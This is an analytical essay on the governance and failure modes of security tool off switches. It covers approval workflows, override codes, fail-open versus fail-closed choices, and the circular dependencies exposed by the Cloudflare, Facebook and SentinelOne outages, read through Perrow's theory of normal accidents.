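Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the approval process in Intune. An administrator submits a change with a written justification, and a different administrator from a designated group approves or rejects it. If the change is approved, the first administrator must select "Complete" before Intune makes it. The rule applies even to administrators with the most powerful roles.

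Requiring approval delays changes, particularly at night. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so Microsoft advises anyone with an urgent change to contact them directly. Requests expire after three days if nobody acts on them. While one is pending, nobody can submit another for the same item, so if a colleague has requested the wrong fix, someone must cancel or reject it before the right one can be submitted.

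The approval system can also deadlock. If an organisation requires approval for changes to administrators' roles before it has given the approvers the roles they need, nobody can approve the change that would fix this. Microsoft documents the deadlock and a fix, which is to delete the approval rule for roles, wait three to five minutes and then assign the roles.

As a compromise based on the thresholds in the table, an organisation could require two people to disable a tool everywhere but let one person suspend it on a single machine for a few hours. An intruder with one stolen account could then expose only one machine at a time, and the security team would have a chance to notice the repeated suspensions.

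### Offline codes

Offline codes let an administrator prove authority to a machine that cannot reach its management server. Carbon Black App Control, a Broadcom product, blocks programs that nobody has approved. If its agent loses contact with the server, it cannot receive new rules or approvals, according to Broadcom's support note *App Control*. VMware, which previously owned the product, documents a code that an administrator can enter on the disconnected machine to relax its policy. Each code works once, on one machine, for up to 500 minutes, after which the machine automatically returns to its original policy.

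An administrator can also enter a duration of zero, in which case the override never expires, so a typing error could make a temporary exception permanent. Even after an override expires, programs installed while it was active can keep running on that machine. The agent stays disconnected from its server until the override ends, so staff cannot supervise it centrally while its protection is weakest.

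A more basic limit is that the codes come from the console. Broadcom's *Using Timed Override To Move Agent Into Local Approval* shows that an administrator generates them there and sets how long each remains valid. They help when a machine is offline, but if the console is down, only codes generated earlier are any use. For an unplanned console outage, another Broadcom support note, *App Control*, describes using a password the organisation has set beforehand. An administrator can use it at each machine to relax enforcement, which could take days across thousands of machines.

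Anyone who prepares codes or passwords in advance also has to guard them. VMware tells administrators never to send override codes in clear text and to delete every record of a code after use. It also notes that when an organisation changes its App Control password, offline machines keep the old one. A technician who has only the new password cannot unlock those machines, and if the old password was leaked, it still works on them.

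Sophos lets customers export their device passwords to a file so the passwords are available during an incident, according to Sophos' *New feature*. A printed copy in a safe would survive the loss of every computer system in the building, but a copy on a shared drive might give an intruder the password to every machine.

An administrator can also lose a password by deleting a laptop's record from the console while the agent is still installed, which may leave the agent locked. Sophos' *Restore deleted devices and recover Tamper Protection passwords* says Sophos keeps the passwords of deleted devices for 120 days. Sophos no longer requires a password to uninstall the agent on Windows 10, Windows Server 2016, or later versions of either, so most current Windows machines avoid this problem.

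### Time-limited disabling

Microsoft and Sophos both restore protection after four hours, in case an administrator forgets to. A time limit also reduces the harm from a forged command, though perhaps not by much, since an intruder may need far less than four hours.

The limit is a problem when the tool is at fault, because the tool does not stay off. Suppose Defender is blocking the prescription program and an administrator starts troubleshooting mode at 10 p.m. Even with a second session, the computer will have used its eight hours by about 6 a.m. The allowance resets 24 hours after the first session began, so the block could return for about 16 hours, including the whole working day. To prevent that, someone has to change the central policy or exempt the computer before morning, and both require a working console.

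## Dependence: when switching off leaves the organisation exposed

An administrator with the right password, a colleague's approval and a working console may still have good reason to leave a faulty security tool running. A factory press does no more harm once it stops, so an operator can stop it first and investigate afterwards. But when a firewall stops, traffic keeps arriving. If that traffic passes without inspection, any attacks in it get through too. If nothing passes, customers can't reach the organisation.

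Some machinery has the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) cautions that cutting the power to some industrial equipment may be impossible or unwise, and suggests failing to a known state as one alternative. A pump that cools a chemical reactor is more like a firewall than a press, because engineers have to decide in advance what should happen when it stops.

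### Fail open, fail closed and fail stale

A security tool that can no longer do its normal work can behave in one of three ways:

- **Fail open**: everything the tool would have checked goes through.
- **Fail closed**: nothing the tool would have checked goes through.
- **Fail stale**: the tool keeps checking, using the last configuration that worked.

Failing stale works only while the tool's program can still run. It helps when an update is bad, but not when the program has crashed or an administrator has stopped it, so every tool also needs to be set to fail open or fail closed.

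Official guidance does not settle that choice. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes two that could conflict for a hospital. The first, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, covers routers, firewalls and application gateways. If such a device fails, the failure must not let outside information into it, which amounts to failing closed. The second, in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, lets the organisation choose the failure state that suits its mission, and mentions preventing injury to people.

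A tool can also fail in a way that nobody planned. On 18 November 2025 a faulty data file broke the bot filter at Cloudflare, a company that relays and screens traffic for many of the world's websites. The filter scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and customers write rules that use the score. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, describes two results. On the newer version of Cloudflare's relay software, visitors got error pages instead of the sites they wanted. On the older version, requests went through but every one received a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that didn't use the score were unaffected. A high default score would have let those people in. Whoever sets the value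 that a tool reports when it has no answer therefore decides how it fails, perhaps without realising it.

When a bot filter can't load its latest file, the best fallback is usually an older one. Cloudflare refreshes its file every few minutes, but an hour-old file should still be enough to catch most known bots. If no usable file exists, letting every visitor in for a while usually does less harm than blocking everyone. A concert ticket seller might prefer to block everyone on the morning of a sale, when bots could buy the whole stock in minutes.

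A login gateway should normally fail closed, since one intruder who gets in can read everything behind it. Cloudflare's own gateway, Access, did so in November. Prince reports that every failed login ended at an error page, so none of those users reached an application. People who had already logged in could keep working. In March 2022, the FBI and CISA told organisations to check their login policies for "fail open" scenarios, after Russian state-backed intruders reached the cloud and email accounts of a non-governmental organisation that used multi-factor login. Failing stale is also risky here, because an old list of users would still admit an employee who has since been dismissed.

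The hospital workstation is a harder case. Suppose nurses use it to look up prescriptions, and its endpoint agent receives an update it cannot read. The agent can keep using its previous detection content for a few hours with little added risk. If the agent cannot run at all, failing closed would stop nurses from using the computer, and a late or wrong dose could injure a patient. Failing open is better, provided the hospital limits the workstation to the prescription and records systems until the agent works again. But if ransomware is already spreading through the hospital, an unprotected workstation could help it reach every ward, and working from paper charts for a few hours may do less harm. Staff therefore need a way to override the default.

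### When to stop a faulty tool

Those choices concern a tool that has already failed. Often the tool is still running but doing harm, and somebody must decide whether to stop it before the repair is ready. Let *h* be the hourly loss from the malfunction, *e* the hourly loss from exposure while the tool is off, *T* the hours until the repair, and *c* the fixed cost of stopping and restarting. Leaving the tool on costs *hT*, and stopping it costs *eT* + *c*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

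(*h* − *e*)*T* > *c*.

Suppose a web application firewall is turning away an online shop's customers and the repair will take two hours. In this invented example, the malfunction costs £20,000 an hour, exposure would cost £5,000 an hour, and stopping and restarting the firewall would cost £10,000. Over the two hours, switching it off would save £30,000 before the cost of stopping and restarting. That is more than £10,000, so the shop should stop the firewall. If exposure would cost £18,000 an hour, the saving falls to £4,000 and the shop should leave it running. The two options cost the same when exposure costs £15,000 an hour.

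The shop can estimate *h* from the fall in its orders and get a fair idea of *c* from a rehearsal. Published figures rarely fit a particular company. For example, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports an estimate by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, that downtime can cost about $900,000 an hour. That figure comes from a report on 2,000 of the world's largest companies, so it is probably far too high for a single online shop.

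Exposure is the hardest to estimate because the loss is usually nothing and occasionally very large. *e* is roughly the hourly chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage. If a serious breach would cost the shop £5 million, then *e* is £5,000 when the chance is 1 in 1,000 an hour, and £18,000 when it is about 1 in 280. Those two chances lead to opposite decisions, but the shop's own records could not show which was right. Experience doesn't help much, since an intruder who got in while the tool was off may stay hidden for weeks. A company that could not survive a £5 million loss should also give the risk more weight than this average does.

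Underestimating the repair time can cause a different mistake. Suppose engineers keep reporting that the repair will take another half an hour. With *e* at £5,000, half an hour gives £7,500 on the left-hand side, so waiting looks right each time. If the repair takes two hours, the shop loses £40,000 by waiting, when switching the tool off at the start would have cost £20,000. A manager can avoid this by setting a deadline at the start and switching the tool off when it passes, whatever the latest forecast.

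The formula compares only two choices, and a partial stop may be better than either. The table uses the same shop, where exposure is £5,000 an hour for a full stop and much less if staff disable only one rule.

| Choice (invented figures, two-hour repair) | Malfunction | Exposure | Stopping and restarting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the firewall running | £40,000 | £0 | £0 | £40,000 |
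| Stop the whole firewall | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Disable only the faulty rule | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |

Staff can choose the last option only if they know which rule is at fault, and finding out may take most of the two hours.

### Customers who bypassed Cloudflare

The November outage forced many organisations to make this decision without preparation. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported the next day that some customers had routed their traffic around Cloudflare to keep their sites reachable. Many others wanted to leave but could not, because they couldn't reach Cloudflare's portal or Cloudflare also ran their domain name service, which directs visitors to a site's address.

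Those who left also lost Cloudflare's filtering. Aaron Turner, a faculty member at the advisory firm IANS Research, told Krebs on Security that the firewall does a good job against the ten most common types of attack on web applications. His examples included trying stolen passwords in bulk and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Turner suggested that some developers "could have been lazy" about SQL injection because Cloudflare stopped it before it reached their code. If so, an organisation's exposure grows while the filter works, because nobody finds or fixes the flaws behind it.

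One company that Turner was advising saw a huge increase in its log volume and was still trying to work out how much of the traffic was malicious. The logs would have grown even without more attacks. Cloudflare normally blocks some requests and answers others from stored copies, so neither kind reaches the customer's server. Once a customer bypasses Cloudflare, the server receives and logs all of them.

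Turner also thought that criminal groups had probably noticed which shops had dropped their protection, since changes to domain records are public, and had launched new attacks. That is plausible, and it would make exposure more dangerous the longer it lasts. But Krebs on Security names no organisation that suffered a breach during the bypass. The evidence is one adviser's account of one unnamed client, plus his informed guesses about developers and criminals, all given within a day of the outage. It shows that some organisations gave up protection to stay online and could not quickly tell what harm this had done. Measuring that harm would require comparing confirmed intrusions at sites that bypassed Cloudflare with those at similar sites that waited.

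Turner described a window of about eight hours in which several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare, but in Prince's timeline most traffic was flowing again after about three. If both are right, some sites stayed exposed long after the fault had gone. The stopping formula above uses one *T* for both the malfunction and the exposure, so it understates the cost of stopping when the exposure lasts longer. With the invented costs from the first example, three hours of malfunction would cost £60,000. Bypassing the filter would cost £25,000 if exposure also lasted three hours, but £50,000 if it lasted eight.

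Reversing a bypass takes work because people improvise under pressure. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber listed questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone had set up new services or supplier accounts "just for now". A temporary tunnel that nobody removes leaves the organisation exposed after the filter is back on.

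Another adviser, Martin Greenfield of the consultancy Quod Orbis, recommended spreading firewalls across several zones and using more than one domain name provider. A second firewall on standby would reduce *e* directly, since traffic would still pass through a filter. But the organisation would have to keep the standby's rules current all year, or discover in an emergency that it blocks the wrong things.

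### Cloudflare's revised failure modes

After a second, shorter outage on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) promised to make its systems fail open more often. When a configuration file was corrupt or out of range, they would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two points at which the November failure could have been made harmless. The program that read the bad file could have used a set of tested defaults, though it would have lost some recent tuning. And when the bot filter failed, the relay software could have given each request a "passable classification" and let it through instead of returning an error.

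In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished this work. Its systems now use the last known good configuration where they can. Where they can't, product teams have reviewed each way a service might fail and decided whether it should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot filter received another unreadable file, it would reject that file and keep the old one, or fail open if the old one were missing.

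This policy is better than a single default for everything because it allows a bot filter and a login gateway to fail differently. Its weakness is that a program cannot easily judge whether a configuration is "good". It can easily detect a file that is too large or badly formed, but a well-formed file with a rule that blocks half of all customers would pass the same test and become the configuration to fall back on. Cloudflare relies on releasing changes gradually to catch such files. Its claim that the November fault would now affect only a small share of traffic is a prediction about its own system.

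Keeping the old configuration also leaves an organisation exposed when it needs the new one. On 25 November 2026, some Cloudflare customers faced delays in updating firewall rules, including their custom lists, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026). Existing rules would not have stopped an attacker whom a customer was trying to add to a list that morning.

### Attackers who cause the failure

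If a tool fails open, an attacker has a reason to make it fail. Failing open has its own entry, *CWE-636*, in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to the entry, designers typically choose it to keep down administration and support costs. One example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. An attacker can flood the switch with false entries until its address table overflows, and some switches then send every message to every machine, including the attacker's. Another example is a web browser that dropped one of its protections after failed connections, which let attackers past the barrier between websites.

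Whether a security tool should fail open, letting everyone through when it stops working, depends partly on how often attackers cause the failures. Suppose that blocking everyone costs a shop £20,000 an hour, and that failing open after an accident costs £5,000 an hour. If an attacker caused the failure, they are already waiting to get in, so failing open might cost £500,000 an hour. With these invented figures, failing open is cheaper on average only if attackers cause less than about 3% of failures, so even rare sabotage can make it the wrong choice.

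A second layer of defence changes the result considerably. If another filter, or well-written code behind the firewall, stopped nine in ten of the attacks, both exposure costs would fall by 90%. Failing open would then cost less as long as attackers caused fewer than about 39% of failures. Failing stale also helps, because an attacker who corrupts an update still faces a filter that is only slightly outdated.

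Failing closed still leaves attackers a reason to crash a filter, because blocking every customer helps an attacker who wants to shut the business down. The choice between failing open and failing closed depends partly on whether the organisation has more to fear from theft or from disruption. In either case, engineers can make failures harder to cause and limit their effects. MITRE's remedy for the switch is to limit how many entries each connection can add, so that a flood on one connection does not disrupt the others.

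Cloudflare traced both outages to its own changes and found no attack, so neither directly supports the objection. But they show that accidents can block access to a very large number of sites. Failing open after trying the old configuration seems justified for a bot filter with other defences behind it, but the objection is decisive for a login gateway, where an attacker may need to get through only once.

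### Contracts that require protection

Stopping a tool may also breach a contract. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), usually because their contracts with banks or card companies require it. Requirement 5.3.5, which Microsoft reproduces, forbids users to disable or alter anti-malware software unless management has authorised it case by case, for a limited time. The notes in myctrl.tools' *5.3.5 Anti-malware mechanisms cannot be disabled or altered by users* add that there must be a legitimate technical need, and that the business may need extra security measures while the protection is off.

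The standard permits a temporary stop but requires a formal decision. At night, finding a manager to authorise the stop could take longer than the stop would last. A business can name the people who may give authorisation and prepare the form in advance, although the phrase "case by case" appears to rule out blanket permission.

Websites that take card payments face a stricter rule. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.2*, they must have an automated tool in front of them that continually detects and prevents attacks and is "actively running". The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, confirms that this requirement replaced an older alternative after 31 March 2025. A merchant that bypassed its only web application firewall in November 2025 while still taking card payments probably broke this rule.

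But requirement 6.4.2 lets a merchant stop a firewall from blocking customers without switching it off. The tool may either block attacks or raise alerts that somebody investigates immediately, so the merchant could switch it to alerts only and assign staff to read them. This is safer than a bypass and keeps a record of what came through, but it works only if enough people are available to investigate immediately.

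In the stopping rule, contractual penalties and the work of getting authorisation add to *c*. In the first example, stopping would still be worthwhile unless they added more than £20,000. Insurance terms could also add to *c*. Cyber insurers often ask applicants whether they run endpoint protection, and a policy might make cover depend on the answer remaining true. Whether two hours without protection on one server would matter depends on the policy's wording, so an organisation should ask its insurer before it needs to stop anything.

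## Shared dependencies: when a failure disables its own off switch

An organisation that wants to stop a faulty tool may be unable to reach the controls. This happened to many Cloudflare customers on 18 November 2025, when the fault that was breaking their websites also broke the page where they logged in to change their settings.

### Coupling, complexity and circular dependencies

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the reactor core melted. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Perrow concluded that two design properties make such accidents inevitable in some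 systems, however hard people try to prevent them.

One is tight coupling, which Perrow's book describes as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. The other property is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not see or immediately understand.

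A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and vice versa. In Perrow's examples, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. Perrow expects trouble where both properties are strong, as in a nuclear plant.

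Two traits on Perrow's list matter especially for off switches. Complex systems have common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on one part and fail when it does. Tightly coupled systems often have only one way to reach a goal. If the only route to a tool's off switch runs through a part the tool also needs, one failure can break both the tool and the switch.

In the worst case the result is a circular dependency, where people can't reach the tool that repairs a system unless that system is already working. Suppose an endpoint agent wrongly isolates the server that handles a company's logins. An analyst could release the server from the security console, but the console uses that same server to check logins. Both systems work well on ordinary days, so nobody may notice the dependency until the server is offline. The company could easily have avoided this by giving the console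 one emergency account with its own password.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The faulty file that broke Cloudflare's bot filter that day was a "feature file", a list of the traits that the filter's machine-learning model uses to score each request. Prince explains that a database query built this file every five minutes and that Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network.

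At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database so that queries would run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, which would let them control access more precisely. The change also made a second, underlying set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying which database to use, so it now returned duplicates.

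The filter normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, a limit set because the software reserved memory in advance to run faster. The new file exceeded that limit. (The number of features must have more than tripled, although Prince describes the file as having doubled in size.) The newer version of Cloudflare's relay software, the core proxy, crashed instead of rejecting the file, and customers' websites failed.

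The websites then recovered and failed again. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, so each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the network-monitoring company's own measurements, describes the same pattern, in which a test of one site might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45. The gradual change, normally a safety measure, made the fault harder to recognise because the file still went everywhere at once.

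Internal errors rarely come and go like this, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran entirely on another company's systems. This was a coincidence, but some staff took it as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. In the internal chat, they wondered whether Aisuru, the source of several recent floods of hostile traffic, was responsible.

The table follows Prince's account of the day.

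| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20–11:28 | Websites begin to fail (Prince gives both times) |
| 11:30 | Customers who are not already logged in lose access to the dashboard |
| 11:31–11:35 | An automated test detects the problem; staff begin to investigate and open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff put bypasses in place for two internal services, which reduces the damage |
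| 13:10 | Dashboard logins work again |
| 13:37 | Staff, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, concentrate on restoring an older one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and release of new feature files and finish testing the older one |
| 14:30 | Staff release the good file worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of login attempts overloads the dashboard, and customers have trouble logging in again |
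| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

For the first hour and a half, staff concentrated on the wrong component. They first noticed symptoms in Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use, so they tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Cloudflare's debugging software also automatically attached extra information to each error, and there were so many errors that this slowed down the requests that still got through.

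### The link that locked customers out

Customers control the bot filter through Cloudflare's dashboard. The login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. A fault in the bot filter also disrupted Turnstile, which locked customers out of the dashboard they needed to control the filter.

The dependencies formed a chain:

1. The dashboard's login page needed Turnstile, and some of the dashboard's functions also needed Workers KV.
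2. Turnstile needed Workers KV.
3. Workers KV needed the core proxy.
4. The core proxy needed the bot filter to run without crashing.
5. The bot filter needed a feature file with no more than 200 features.

Customers had to log in to the dashboard to turn off the bot filter, but they couldn't log in unless the bot filter was working.

Customers regained access once Workers KV stopped relying on the core proxy software that was crashing. According to Prince, staff patched Workers KV to bypass the proxy at 13:04, and logins returned at 13:10. Staff did not replace the faulty file until 80 minutes later. The bypass came close to an experiment on that dependency, since the file was still in circulation and the rest of the chain was unchanged. Prince's timeline describes the bypass slightly differently, as a fallback to an older version of the proxy, which gave wrong bot scores but did not crash.

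Removing Turnstile from the login page would probably have helped less. Prince attributes the first lockout to Workers KV, and parts of the dashboard depended directly on it, so customers might have logged in and still been unable to load the settings.

Customers who were already logged in could keep using the dashboard. According to Cloudflare's December 2025 plan, customers could also get in with an API token, a credential that lets a program change settings without going through the login page. ThousandEyes saw the first customers redirect their traffic away from Cloudflare at about 11:48, when dashboard logins were failing. Those customers must have already been logged in, had a token, or kept their domain records with another company. The social network X left Cloudflare at about 13:40 and returned the next day. Its site stayed up in the meantime, but a connection from Tokyo took about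 112 milliseconds instead of 1.2.

A token is a good precaution, but it can fail along with the dashboard. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and API both had problems for 2 hours and 13 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) told customers that its security features were still working, but customers could not rely on being able to change their settings. Those who kept their domain records at another company could still have routed their traffic away from Cloudflare.

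The second lockout in November 2025 began at 14:40, when users who had failed to log in earlier tried again and overloaded the dashboard. It lasted until Cloudflare added capacity. An emergency login that shares servers with the ordinary one could fail in the same way just after a repair, when administrators most want to check their settings.

### Staff locked out of their own tools

Cloudflare's engineers had access problems too. In its December plan, the company admitted that its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed to fix the problem, and that circular dependencies had slowed the repair because some internal systems were also down. Cloudflare puts all its tools behind strict login checks to protect customers' data.

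According to Cloudflare's 2026 report on the completed work, the company protects its own infrastructure with the products it sells, so an outage across its network can remove the routes that engineers need to end the outage. One of those products, the login gateway Access, rejected most people until the bypass at 13:05. Cloudflare does not name the product that blocked its staff, but it was probably Access.

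The timeline gives a rough idea of how long the lockout delayed recovery. Staff became confident about the cause about 129 minutes after the first errors, stopped the bad files 47 minutes later, and released a good one 6 minutes after that. If the lockout delayed only the repair, better access could have saved at most about 50 minutes of a three-hour outage, but it could have saved more if staff also lacked the tools to diagnose the fault. Even so, the misleading signs of an attack may well have delayed staff more than the locked tools did.

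Cloudflare had already had this login problem on 12 June 2025, when the storage behind Workers KV failed, partly because of an outage at another cloud company. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. Customers had three ways to log in to the dashboard, and all three stopped working because they depended on Workers KV. Signing in with a Google account used it directly. Password logins needed Turnstile and company-wide single sign-on needed Access, both of which relied on Workers KV.

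The June outage also disrupted WARP, a Cloudflare program that sends a laptop's traffic through the company's network for inspection. The outage completely disabled the emergency override for disconnecting WARP, because the override depended on Workers KV.

Afterwards, Cloudflare set out to make the storage more reliable and to protect each product from any single point of failure. But the login page still depended on Workers KV in November, when Workers KV failed for an unrelated reason.

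### Facebook's last way in, and SentinelOne's missing routes

In Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, the backup route failed as well. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres, and it disconnected the whole network. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

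Facebook's domain name servers then made the failure worse. Each was designed to withdraw from the internet if it could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was bad. That is sensible when one location has a problem, but every location had lost the backbone, so they all withdrew and nobody could reach servers that were still running.

Engineers lost both their normal connection to the data centres and the out-of-band connection, a separate one meant for emergencies. Many of their investigation tools also failed because they needed the domain name service. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which took time because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. This worked, so recovery did not depend entirely on the systems that had failed. A company that rents all its servers from a cloud provider may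 have no data centre its staff can enter.

In SentinelOne's outage on 29 May 2025, customers lost control, but no engineers were reported locked out. When a new account was created, an old control system that the company was about to retire replaced a set of network routes with an empty table. The console and the programming interface both needed those routes, so customers could not use one when the other failed. Engineers identified the missing routes within 50 minutes but took more than five and a half hours to restore them all, partly because they had to rebuild some by hand. Emergency logins would have helped them little, but a tested backup of the routes might have saved hours.

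SentinelOne also had no status page independent of its production systems. It emailed all its customers nearly five hours after the failure began. Until then, customers who could not log in had to look for notices on the support portal or Reddit to find out whether the fault was SentinelOne's or their own.

### Break-glass access and drills

Break-glass access lets staff bypass normal approval or login in an emergency, and the organisation logs and reviews its use. Cloudflare already had it in November, but only a handful of people could use it, and only for a few tools. Cloudflare reports that it then audited the tools staff need to see, debug and change its systems. It built backup authorisation paths for 18 key services, with emergency scripts to support them. After exercises in small teams, it held an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

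This is reasonable evidence that the paths exist and that many engineers have practised using them. It is weaker evidence that they would work in an outage like November's, because Cloudflare gives no times or failure rates and does not say whether the drill cut off the normal login systems. A more convincing test would disable those systems and measure how long an engineer on duty takes to stop a particular feature. The 18 paths are for staff, and Cloudflare's report does not say whether customers still need Turnstile to log in.

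Facebook's experience suggests that drills can help recovery but may leave gaps. The company regularly ran "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. After the 2021 repair, turning everything on at once could have caused new crashes, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Facebook credits the exercises with teaching staff to restore the load gradually, and no further widespread failure followed. But no exercise had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, and staff had not practised regaining access, which went badly.

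Google's guidance for engineers covers the details that such drills tend to expose. Emergency credentials cannot come from the usual single sign-on service, because that service may be down. Their lifetime is also hard to choose. Organisations often make logins expire after a few hours to limit the damage from theft, but an outage that lasts longer can lock the engineer out during the repair. The team also needs another way to talk if its chat service fails, and internet phones may fail for the same reason.

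Google warns that a break-glass tool can fail even when the technology works, because the people using it are under stress and rarely use it. It recommends keeping emergency procedures as close as possible to everyday ones. It also keeps essential services on self-contained racks in different regions, so that some engineers can always reach some of them and extend the repair from there. This arrangement is one answer to a dilemma Perrow describes. Tight coupling favours central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the centre can see the whole system, but complexity favours decisions by the people closest to the fault. Google accepts that its regions may become inconsistent with each other during a repair so that engineers can start one.

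Smaller organisations can take the simpler precaution of keeping emergency accounts. Microsoft advises customers of Entra, its login service, to create at least two and to use them only when normal administrator accounts don't work. These accounts help if a mistaken policy locks out every administrator, but they probably won't help if Entra itself is down, since they belong to the same service. To stay accessible during an Entra outage, a security tool needs at least one account of its own that doesn't rely on Entra.

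An administrator can look for circular dependencies by listing everything needed to use the off switch, including the network, the domain name service, the login service and the phone that receives the login code. Anything on the list that the tool can block, or that fails when the tool fails, needs an alternative. The list will probably be incomplete. Google notes that rebuilding a system from scratch can reveal circular dependencies that nobody knew about, so it is worth trying before an emergency.

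### Does every emergency path let attackers in?

Security staff may reasonably object that a path around the login system is what an intruder wants. Google warns that special accounts exempt from the normal means of revoking access are very attractive targets. In a small example from the June outage, Cloudflare used prepared kill switches to let visitors past the failing parts of Turnstile. While the switches were on, a token proving that a visitor had passed the check could be used more than once, so an attacker could have reused an old one. Hartman and Desai add that bots still failed the check itself and could not obtain new tokens.

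Facebook largely agreed with the objection. It acknowledged that measures against intruders slowed the recovery, but judged the delay worth accepting for much better security on every other day. That judgement depends on such outages being rare and on the last remaining way in still working.

An emergency path is worth having, on average, when *S* > *qD*, where *S* is the yearly outage cost it saves, *q* is the yearly chance that an attacker breaks in through it, and *D* is the damage from such a break-in. As an invented example, suppose a lockout adds an hour to one outage every two years, costing a company £2 million each time, so that *S* is £1 million. If a break-in would cost £50 million, the path is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 2%.

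The number of paths also matters. If the company opened 18 paths, each with an independent 0.2% chance of a break-in per year, the combined chance would be about 3.5% a year, and the added risk would outweigh the benefit. At 0.1% each, the total would be about 1.8%, which is barely worthwhile. The company could run all 18 through one emergency login to give attackers fewer ways in, but that login would become a single point of failure.

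Good design can lower *q* considerably. Google recommends testing a break-glass mechanism regularly, monitoring every use, and restricting access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. On networks that normally trust nobody based on location, Google limits emergency access to "panic rooms" with extra physical security, so a remote intruder with a stolen password would still have to get into the building. The emergency path is also easier to monitor than an ordinary administrator account, where an intruder's login is one among hundreds, because any use outside a drill or declared incident is suspicious.

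However, tight restrictions can leave too few people able to use a path, as happened with Cloudflare's earlier ones. A sensible minimum is that somebody on every shift can open the path and knows how to use the tools behind it.

An organisation can also limit what the path can do. If it only lets staff turn off the bot filter or restore yesterday's file, an intruder who finds it can expose websites to bots but cannot read customers' data. The objection is therefore strong for emergency accounts with full administrator rights, but much weaker for a switch with one function. It does not apply to removing a dependency, as Cloudflare did at 13:04, because that restored access through the existing login page.

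### Perrow's critics

Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic. They say he treats accidents as inevitable because he thinks every attempt at safety adds complexity, but the only remedy he considers is redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts, or limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, as ships do by carrying lifeboats.

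The November outage supports their case for separation, since cutting one link gave customers back their controls while the original fault continued. But Cloudflare's 18 backup paths are redundancy, and Perrow's warning still applies to them because each path is another piece of software that can break unnoticed or contain its own flaw.

The criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, whose encyclopedia entry also recommends simpler designs and looser coupling. He notes that air traffic control became safer once narrow routes and separation rules made it less tightly coupled. Perrow disagrees with Dulac and colleagues mainly about how often organisations can make such changes at an acceptable cost.

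Another group of critics, the high-reliability school, argues that training, learning from experience and a strong commitment to safety can keep accidents rare even in dangerous systems. Its examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft well apart so they have time to correct a mistake. Facebook's system was tightly coupled, and its restart gives the school some support, but only for the part of the recovery that staff had rehearsed.

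The November outage is not good evidence that accidents are inevitable. Perrow reserves that claim for failures that combine in ways nobody could have anticipated, and he classes Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable. Cloudflare believes that coding rules it has since adopted would have stopped the faulty code before release, and the June outage had already shown that customers could not log in without Turnstile. Perrow's account of coupling is a much better explanation of why a small error spread so far and disabled the controls. He was reassured when many computers failed over the date change in 2000 but the failures stayed isolated, because the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. Customers who kept their domain records outside Cloudflare were also less tightly coupled to it in November 2025, so they could leave without logging in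 to the failed system.

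## Complexity: untested paths in updates and kill switches

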